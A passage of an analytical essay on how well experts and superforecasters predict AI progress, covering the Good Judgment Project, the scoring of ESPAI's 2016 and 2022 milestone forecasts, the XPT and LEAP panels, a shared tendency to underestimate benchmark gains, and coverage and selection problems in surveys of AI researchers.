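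Averaging can't supply knowledge that nobody has, but the average is worthless only if the researchers have no relevant knowledge to pool, which seems unlikely. A robotics researcher probably knows something useful about how long robots will take to do surgery, even if she knows little about the other tasks in HLMI. AI Impacts similarly wrote in its 2015 page that individual predictions are often wrong by decades, yet the aggregate "may still be quite informative". It called this a guess because it had not studied in depth how badly experts do on such questions.

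### Training and feedback in the Good Judgment Project

Political forecasting is a useful comparison because intelligence analysts were on Shanteau's list of poor performers, and the Good Judgment Project set out to improve forecasts of the events they study. The project won the geopolitical tournaments that supplied much of the evidence on extremizing. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's experiments over two years on 199 questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days.

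The team randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to forecast alone or in groups. The training in probability took about 45 minutes and taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and other common errors. After the first year, the team put the 60 best performers, the superforecasters, into groups of their own.

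The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions open at least a month. This version of the score runs from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
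| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. The superforecasters did far better than everyone else and showed no sign of falling back towards the average, as they would have if their first-year scores had been mainly luck. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that differences in skill among 743 of the participants were "surprisingly consistent over time". Poor results in a profession therefore don't prove that its subject is unpredictable.

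Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training experiments for all four years of the tournament. Less than an hour of training improved scores by 6% to 12% each year. Trained forecasters did best when they said they had compared the question with similar past events. Their average Brier score on those forecasts was 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts in which they cited any of the principles they had learned. They may have used comparisons mostly on easier questions, so the method may not account for the whole gap.

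The evidence on feedback is less encouraging. Participants could see their own Brier scores, and Mellers and colleagues think this helped them become well calibrated. But every participant had this feedback, so the experiment didn't measure how they would have done without it. If seeing scores were enough to improve forecasts, people returning for another year should have done better than newcomers.

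Chang and colleagues found no significant improvement of this kind. In the second year, untrained returning forecasters and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39. In the third, the returning forecasters did slightly worse than the newcomers (0.36 against 0.33), although some of the newcomers may have gained experience in other teams before joining. Chang and colleagues think feedback is necessary for improvement but probably not sufficient. This suggests that just sending AI researchers their scores might not make them much better at forecasting.

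### From months to decades

The average tournament question lasted months. When the 2023 survey closed, HLMI's published date was 24 years away, more than 80 times as long. Philip Tetlock, one of the Good Judgment Project's researchers, had spent many years before the project collecting long-term forecasts of political and economic events. He published the results in 2005, and Kahneman and Klein summarise them as showing that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at making accurate long-term political forecasts.

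They take this as a sign that the task is "simply impossible", because history depends on too many accidents. If the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, and nobody could say how.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence for it. If experts and newspaper readers do equally well, expertise isn't helping, but both groups could still be doing better than chance. Technology may also depend less on accidents than politics does. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. They judged by this test that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, needed little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. An AI breakthrough that depended on one person's insight would be much less predictable.

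The tournament scores provide a little evidence about whether skill lasts over longer time horizons. The superforecasters had a large advantage over untrained people working alone, but it was smaller when the outcome was further away. Their average score was 73% lower (lower is better) in the last week before a question closed, and 46% lower in the first week. Their advantage grew towards the end partly because they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone, and frequent revision helps most near the end.

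None of this evidence measures forecasting skill over 20 years. 80,000 Hours warns that people chosen for their accuracy on near-term current events might not do as well on distant and radically new ones. The warning is reasonable, since a forecast of HLMI made today can't take account of next year's news. The shrinking advantage fits the sceptic's view but doesn't establish that the advantage eventually disappears.

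### A panel built to keep score

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) could provide better evidence. The Institute launched it in June 2025, surveys its members every month, and plans to continue for three years. The members include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, and 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public also answer the surveys. Panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three rounds.

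Unlike ESPAI's HLMI question, most of LEAP's questions have answers that the Institute can look up. For example, panelists have forecast the share of U.S. rideshare trips that will use self-driving cars at the end of 2030, and the share of U.S. electricity that AI will consume. A few questions depend on the panel's own future answers. One asks what percentage of panelists will choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in December 2030. This format caused problems when the Institute reported the results.

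The Institute says that verifiable forecasts encourage disciplined thinking and will let it track whose predictions prove most accurate. Its stated principles for LEAP don't include showing panelists their own scores. If panelists don't see their scores, LEAP would do little to improve their forecasting skill, though it could still measure it.

Another limitation is that many of the early questions are about 2030 or 2040, after the last planned survey. On questions with a deadline, such as whether AI will solve a mathematics benchmark by 2030, early scores will also favour people who expected fast progress, whether or not they were good forecasters. If AI solves the benchmark in 2027, forecasts can be scored immediately, but a failure to solve it can't be confirmed until the end of 2030.

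If LEAP keeps the same members long enough, it could compare their accuracy on questions one year and five years ahead. That would directly test whether skill lasts over a longer period, though most published HLMI dates are much more than five years away.

### Acting on rough estimates

Governments have to make decisions about AI before these forecasts can be scored. Grace defends ESPAI by arguing that governments will rely on guesses anyway, and that researchers' guesses are often better than their own. She still wants readers to treat the answers as rough estimates. If the answers suggest a serious problem, she thinks urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

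If experts predict the distant future no better than newspaper readers do, a sceptic could object that a minister's own guess might be just as good. That would weaken the defence of expert forecasts, but a published forecast would still have the advantage that other people can examine it now and score it later.

80,000 Hours makes a stronger case for acting on divided opinion, arguing that if 30% of experts said your airplane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, you would be foolish to ignore the danger. The comparison assumes the experts are good at judging airplanes, as engineers may well be after long experience with clear feedback. The sceptic denies that AI researchers are similarly good at judging when HLMI will arrive. Even so, precautions may be worth taking on weak evidence if they require few resources and the possible harm is very large.

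The sceptic's argument also applies to people who are sure that HLMI is far away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that everyone should be much less certain about any predicted date for AI, not that AI would arrive late. Someone who rejects a forecast of 2047 because nobody can predict HLMI has no more reason to rule out 2035 than 2100.

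## How combined forecasts of AI have scored

HLMI has not arrived, but many forecasts of smaller steps in AI can now be checked. Each combined forecast can be compared with the individual forecasts behind it and with what happened. When forecasters share a bias, their combined forecast can be better than their individual ones and still be far from what happened.

The researchers who ran the 2016 ESPAI pointed out in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that respondents expected many of the milestones within ten years, so whether these were reached on time would provide evidence of how reliable the experts were. The researchers had some hope that the forecasts would do well. Individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but they noted that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular, and AI experts might be able to extend similar trends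 in their own field.

### The 2016 milestones

In 2023, the essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 forecasts for 32 tasks with what AI had done since. For each task, he compared the median year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of success with the year he thought AI first succeeded. He found that AI had done six tasks earlier than forecast and six later, with no consistent bias. Respondents had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2023, and he thought it first did so that year. Only one task, beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, had passed the date by which respondents were 90% sure of success.

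The even split looks less reassuring once the tasks are sorted by forecast date. This table uses the dates in Alexander's article.

| 2016 forecast | Tasks | Done early | Done on time | Late or overdue | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 11 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 2024 to 2026 | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| After 2026 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

(The table has seven late tasks where Alexander counts six. Two of the seven were only a year late.)

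Respondents expected AI to do eleven of the tasks by 2023. It did none of them early, and some, including laundry folding, StarCraft and telephone banking, were still undone. The six tasks that AI did early were all forecast for 2026, and in 2023 any task with that date that AI had not yet done was still undecided. Respondents therefore seem to have expected too much in the short run, while their ten-year forecasts may have been too cautious.

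Fifteen of the 32 tasks had a forecast date of 2026. If those dates were accurate medians, AI should have done about half of the fifteen by the end of that year. It had already done six by 2023, which was somewhat ahead of schedule. The other nine reach their forecast date at the end of 2026, so a new scoring could easily change the result.

The result also depends on debatable verdicts. Alexander calls the dating "hard and subjective" and refers to three judges who ruled on whether AI had met particular milestones. All three accepted that AI could play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, because the program Pluribus beat professional players, including a former champion, in 2019. Someone could reasonably object that winning a match doesn't show that a player would get through a large tournament. The milestone "Give good answers to questions for which there is no definite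 correct answer", which Alexander dates to 2022, is even vaguer. If a stricter judge reversed two of the early verdicts, the score would be four early and six late. With so few tasks, a modest bias in either direction would be hard to detect.

Alexander scored only the medians, so his article does not show whether they did better than the individual respondents' answers.

### The same tasks in 2022

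When the team repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, six years after the first survey, the median forecast moved to a later year for 27 of the 32 tasks. The typical delay was three years. Forecasts for a few very hard tasks moved earlier. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066, while those in 2022 expected it by 2037.

Grace wanted the two rounds to match, so she kept tasks that AI had arguably already done. The clearest case is the poker milestone, which Alexander's judges thought AI had met in 2019 but the 2022 respondents forecast for 2027. They also forecast 2025 for writing simple sorting programs in Python, which Alexander dates to 2021. He acknowledges that judging them on these tasks may be a little unfair, because someone who sees an already completed task in a survey about the future might assume the question means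 something harder.

Five tasks provide a cleaner test. According to the judges, ChatGPT could do them when OpenAI released it, about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts had put them four to ten years away.

Alexander counts nine tasks that came earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none that came on time or late. The absence of late tasks isn't informative, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest forecast date was 2024. But eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents gave them only a 10% chance of happening. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should come that early. The excess is evidence that respondents underestimated AI progress, but it is weaker than it looks, because some of the eight had happened before the survey and a single product accounts for five.

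Alexander suspects that respondents choose a waiting time that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever the current year is. The dates fit this fairly well. In the 2016 survey, 18 of the 32 forecasts were exactly five or ten years away, and in the 2022 survey, 22 were. But people who are unsure and honestly round their answers would produce the same round numbers. If respondents do always place medium-hard tasks five or ten years away, their forecasts will look accurate when progress matches that pace and far too slow when it accelerates.

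Respondents in 2022 not only expected AI to do the tasks too late but also misjudged which tasks were harder than others. The correlation between the order in which they expected AI to do the tasks and the order in which it did them was only about 0.1 to 0.2. Being late by the same number of years on every task would not have changed the order. They expected Angry Birds to come first, but AI still had not done it a year later.

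### Practised forecasters

People on Metaculus forecast regularly, unlike most ESPAI respondents, and have a longer record on AI. From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that collects data on the field, ran a tournament with 100 questions chosen for their value to policymakers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the community's average Brier score was 0.146 on the questions resolved by then, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

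Alexander also describes an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared the Metaculus community's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The community beat the formula on the 56 AI questions, but by less than usual (0.88 on his measure, against 1.25 for all questions). This could mean that AI is unusually hard to forecast, or just that the site has harder questions about it. The scores show that combined forecasts of AI can be useful over short periods, but not whether the errors leaned towards predicting too much progress or too little.

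The best evidence on both points comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity and developments that might affect those threats, including progress in AI. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the Institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these numbers may be swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered one of the questions.

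Participants forecast alone, then joined online groups and could revise their answers after discussion. Superforecasters and experts were initially in separate groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded written arguments that helped others forecast better. Respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), whereas ESPAI takes about 16 minutes.

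### What the tournament's median got right and wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the organisers scored them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

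The median forecast was clearly more accurate than individual participants' forecasts, by about one standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between an average member of a group and someone better than five-sixths of it. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and climate technology. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes.

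On AI, the participants were much too cautious. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
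| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance a group gave of AI doing at least as well as it did, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups' averages were far lower, and the superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy on other subjects, had the lower average of the two.

Very few AI experts took part, so their results may not show that they understood their field better. Hadshar reports that only five forecast when AGI would arrive and nine gave a date for a related milestone. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have changed the experts' results a lot.

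The climate results suggest another explanation for the experts' advantage on AI, which is that they may simply have been more hopeful about the technologies they worked on. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million by superforecasters and 0.60 million by experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

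The Institute had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. It compared participants' short-run accuracy with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. But 38 questions measure individual skill only roughly, which would tend to hide a modest relationship. The comparison also can't show whether accurate short-run forecasters will be right about 2100.

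More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he will, and the five AI experts gave 9%.

### Benchmark forecasts before and since

Forecasters had underestimated MATH before the XPT. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of several AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that AI experts and superforecasters both systematically underestimated progress, with actual scores in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", which means forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely. XPT participants finished their forecasts in October 2022, well after Steinhardt's project began, and still put MATH too low.

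The latest evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. In November and December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark drawn from programming contests. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Since the question asks for the best score, the result for 2026 will be at least 33%.

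The benchmark is so small that solving a few more problems within weeks looked like five years of expected progress. According to a comment under the Institute's post, the relevant set contained only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 then solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

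METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their 80% time horizon on software tasks. A horizon of three hours means a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. LEAP members forecast this measure in April and May 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

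On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this was already close to the median forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. The public's forecast was already too low, because the record cannot fall. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was only 18 minutes above the record, and it was also too low if any later model scored higher than that.

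LEAP members have also forecast when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 from the superforecasters, 2030 from the experts and 2033 from the public. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters.

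Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes that announcement. For some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market. Dominus found that none of them had beaten that price by more than chance would explain, after adjusting for the number of forecasters tested. A model could therefore score fairly well by copying the market. Matching a competitor's score is also less than beating it, so it is too early to call LEAP's dates wrong.

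The superforecasters expected faster progress on ForecastBench than the experts did, and almost the same progress on the time horizon. In the 2022 tournament they had been far more cautious than the experts, so a correction based on that difference would already be out of date.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Some people who follow AI closely have made the opposite mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress from 2025 to 2027 with many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated that first-year progress on the measurable items was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at new data. At those rates, a year of the scenario's progress takes 16 to 18 months. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

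The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that checks well-known public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and marked four as wrong, including the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. However, the site looks for the "loudest" predictions, and confident claims about the near future probably attract more attention than cautious ones.

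Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events these leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd includes himself among those who underestimated progress. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now thinks the rates of progress he gave then were too slow.

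Todd's assessment of the company leaders is more favorable than the ledger's, partly because he allows for delay. The ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. That difference matters to someone choosing whom to believe about next year.

None of these overestimates is an aggregate forecast from a large group. The best example of a large group of researchers overestimating AI progress, at least on some kinds of task, is the 2016 ESPAI. In aggregate, its respondents expected AI to do eleven tasks by 2023, but AI did seven of them late or not at all.

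### How strong is the evidence of a shared bias?

Since 2021, forecasters in three projects have underestimated progress on benchmarks in mathematics, language or programming. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the people and the questions were partly different each time. But the results depend on one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

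If the four AI results in the tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a general advance in language models produced all of them, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four individual probabilities. The superforecasters would still have been badly wrong, but their four misses would amount to one error.

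A mistake about spending could have affected many of the tournament's forecasts, because anyone who expected investment to grow slowly would probably have expected slow progress on every benchmark. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field. The superforecasters expected spending on training AI models to grow by 6% to 11% a year and the experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in nearly seven years at 11% growth, but in less than two and a half at 34%. Epoch's figures are estimates too, so they don't prove the participants wrong.

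Some forecasters also read other groups' forecasts. In a quotation collected by Hadshar, one tournament team cited the 2022 ESPAI date of 2059 and recent changes on Metaculus when explaining its AGI forecast. The quotation doesn't show how much the survey's date changed the team's forecast.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Researchers build them to be difficult for current models, and organisers want questions whose answers aren't already obvious. When LiveCodeBench Pro's creators first tested it, no model could solve any of its hard problems without outside tools, so scores on those problems could only rise. Low starting scores alone don't explain the underestimates, since forecasters knew them and could have allowed for rapid improvement. But organisers may choose benchmarks in the areas where AI is advancing fastest, and an average over those benchmarks is weak evidence about slower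 areas.

Another problem is the order in which forecasts resolve. For long-range questions, such as LEAP's about 2030, organisers can score a success as soon as it happens but must wait for the deadline to confirm a failure. Most results scored early will therefore be cases where AI moved faster than expected. Bold predictions about next year, by contrast, can be scored as failures much sooner.

For example, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold at the Olympiad, and the Institute could score that question in 2025 only because AI had succeeded. Without that question, the average probability rises from 24.6% to 30% for experts and from 9.7% to 12.2% for superforecasters, which is still much too low. The three benchmark questions are safer evidence if they asked about 2024, as the climate questions did, because the Institute could then have scored them whatever the outcome.

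The LEAP results are more exposed to this problem. LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon made news before their deadlines because scores rose quickly. If progress had been slow, nobody could have confirmed until the end of the year that the panel's forecasts for 2026 were too high. A fair score for LEAP would cover every question due by a given date, including those that attracted no attention.

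The evidence that forecasters share a tendency to underestimate progress is fairly strong for mathematics, language and programming benchmarks since 2021, but much weaker for AI as a whole. HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the slowest areas as well as the fastest. Moving every forecast earlier to correct for the benchmark results would have made some of them worse. For example, researchers in 2016 expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021, but Alexander still listed the task as undone in 2023.

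## Who is asked: choosing the experts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the groups disagreed far more about extinction than about AI benchmarks. Grace and colleagues list each group's median probability that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100: 0.38% for superforecasters, 2% for specialists in nuclear and biological risk, 3% for AI experts, and 4.75% for people who study threats to human survival in general. The reported risk could therefore be about one in 260 or one in 21, depending on which group is counted as the experts.

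The organisers of an expert survey decide whose views they want, then draw up a sampling frame, the list of people they will invite. Coverage error is the gap between the people on that list and the people whose views they want. For example, an OpenAI researcher who published nothing last year isn't invited to take ESPAI. Non-response occurs when people are invited but don't take part, such as a professor who deletes the invitation. Reminders and a $50 payment might persuade the professor to respond, but they don't reduce coverage error because they are offered only to people on the list.

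The effect on an average is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraction w of the relevant people are missing from the list. If the average answer is L among those listed and M among those missing, the average for everyone is (1 − w)L + wM. A survey that reaches only the listed people is therefore wrong by

L − [(1 − w)L + wM] = w(L − M)

Suppose a tenth of all AI researchers work at frontier companies (those building the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and the list contains none of them. If the listed researchers give HLMI an average probability of 40% by 2040 and the missing ones would give 70%, the survey average is 40% and the average for all AI researchers is 43%, a small error of 3 points. But for someone who wants to know what frontier-company researchers think, everyone relevant is missing, so w is 1 and the error is 30 points.

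### The ESPAI list

In 2016 and 2022, the ESPAI team invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and used the same six venues in 2024. Anyone who had published there in the previous year qualified. The 2022 team wrote to only half of the eligible authors because it shared the addresses with another survey, but chose that half at random, so this should not have biased the result.

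The added venues explain almost none of the 13-year move in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the new venues, who made up about 42% of the total. The two groups' dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were three months apart. For FAOL the gap was 6.3 years, which is small beside the 48-year move in that date since 2022. Most of the gaps for narrower tasks were under seven months, though the groups differed by 4.5 years on beating professional testers at all Atari games. Grace and colleagues don't report which group gave the earlier dates.

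This is good evidence about the four added venues. It is much weaker evidence about researchers who publish in none of the six, because the old and new venues draw on the same community. Of the 1,895 participants from NeurIPS and ICML, 529 had also published in at least one of the added venues.

Even within the six venues, the 2023 team had no working email address for about 15% of the authors it identified, so those authors never received an invitation. Authors who have changed jobs are probably more likely to have an address that no longer works, and some of them will have left a university for a company.

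A list can also include people who don't belong on it. People the 2024 team invited by mistake sent 23% of the replies. Removing those replies fixes the problem as long as the team could identify everyone it invited by mistake.

### Researchers who don't publish

Researchers at the frontier companies are the most obvious gap in ESPAI's list. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think these researchers are probably under-represented, because their companies publish less and less at the six venues. If so, the list may be getting worse, since a researcher who moves from a university to a frontier company and stops publishing drops off it, even if she now knows much more about the latest models.

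The 2023 answers show no large difference between industry and academia. Both groups gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and industry respondents were only slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes (a median of 12.75%, against 10%). But "industry" here covers any company, and everyone in the comparison had recently published. Company researchers who write conference papers may think more like academics than colleagues who don't.

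Interviews suggest a wider divide. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about whether AI will automate AI research and then improve itself faster and faster. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Most of the frontier-company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas.

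The participants' explanations suggest that the divide could come from better information, from incentives, or from who chooses to work where. Company researchers said they had seen progress first-hand and had watched earlier objections fail. They also discussed these scenarios regularly at work, with encouragement from their leaders, while one academic said that anyone who raised them at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". More sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate. Some company researchers added that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the frontier companies.

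The study interviewed 25 people, so it can show what they disagree about but not how common each view is. The team invited 182 researchers. It found some by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The academics it reached had probably thought about the subject more than most academics, so the real divide could be wider than the one in the interviews. The team used an AI model, Claude, to sort the participants' positions for its charts. The questions were about automated research, so the answers don't show how many years apart the two sides' forecasts would be on the HLMI question.

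A few interviews can easily mislead readers about what a wider group of researchers expects. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, yet ESPAI respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Both findings can be true, since the questions differ and many of those respondents may have moved abroad. But someone who read only the interviews might well have guessed that researchers from Asia would give later dates.

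Palisade Research, a nonprofit, approached company researchers more directly. SMARTmania reports that it filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published 12. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore fill the gap in ESPAI's list but introduce a different selection problem.

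### Do optimists become AI researchers?

A complete list of AI researchers would still leave out everyone who considered the field and decided it was unpromising. People who expect AI to succeed soon have more reason to make a career of it. AI Impacts regards this selection effect as one of only two plausible sources of substantial bias in AI forecasts, along with optimistic predictions being more likely to be published. AI Impacts guesses that the selection effect makes the median predicted date around two decades earlier.

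If that guess applied in full to the 2023 survey, the HLMI date would move from 2047 to about 2067, a bigger change than the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But AI Impacts made the guess in 2015, before the first ESPAI, and offered no data for the figure. Elsewhere on the same page, it says only "less than a few decades". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats the concern in 2026 but cites AI Impacts for it, so it adds no independent support.

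Researchers tend to expect faster progress than outsiders. Armstrong's corrected data on past predictions showed this pattern, and Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of U.S. working hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%.

These gaps could arise because optimists join the field or because researchers know more. Someone could separate the two explanations by asking computer science students for a forecast date before they choose a specialty, then seeing which of them go into AI and whether their dates change after they join.

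ESPAI allows a much cruder test. If researchers became optimistic by learning on the job, those with long careers should give different dates from newcomers. In the 2023 survey, time in the field had no significant effect on the date respondents gave for HLMI. This is consistent with researchers already being optimistic when they enter the field, but the comparison covered only 208 respondents in four groups, too few to detect a modest difference. Researchers who became less optimistic may also have left the field, and a survey of those who stayed would miss that change.

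If people who are optimistic about AI progress are more likely to become AI researchers, that isn't a coverage error in a survey of what researchers believe, because the optimists are part of the population being surveyed. This selection matters only when the answers are used as a forecast, and it biases the forecast only if the optimism is mistaken. On recent benchmarks, expert panels expected too little progress, so correcting for their supposed optimism would have increased their error.

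### Other ways of choosing people

The largest alternative to ESPAI is a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, with more than 4,000 respondents. Grace puts the 2025 survey's response rate at 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations, about five times as many as ESPAI sent. She also objects that its organisers selected whom to invite without making clear how. Grace leads ESPAI, so she isn't a neutral judge, but if she is right, readers can't tell whose opinions the survey represents.

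Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 researchers, apparently the same one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In ESPAI, the median respondent in 2024 gave a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Portfolio rightly says these results don't contradict each other, since a person can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something else day to day. Because the two surveys asked different people different questions, comparing them can't show how much the choice of people mattered.

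The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's experts from several professions, so the median expert's forecast depends partly on how many economists, policy specialists and computer scientists it recruited. On a few questions, the panel's membership also affects the outcome being forecast. In a correction to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Institute states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario fits best. The outcome is the panelists' own judgment, so a panel with different members might have a different correct answer.

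Some surveys cover groups that gather because they already care about the subject. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety who attended, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. Those answers can't represent AI researchers in general, or even everyone who works on AI safety.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large the effect of such self-selection can be. Before the event at Harvard University, the audience answered a question about extinction or permanent disempowerment adapted from the 2023 ESPAI. Their mean probability was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI respondents, and their median was around 50%, compared with 5%. The audience chose ranges instead of typing a number, the wording was slightly different, and more than two years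 had passed. Those changes could explain some of the gap, but who attended probably explains much of the tenfold difference in medians.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes the most recent poll, which is also one of the smallest. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had written or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including papers not yet peer-reviewed. About 22% (23 people) said that AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. If Cybernews had drawn the researchers at random, the margin of error on the 22% would be about eight points either way, but Playtech doesn't explain how Cybernews found them.

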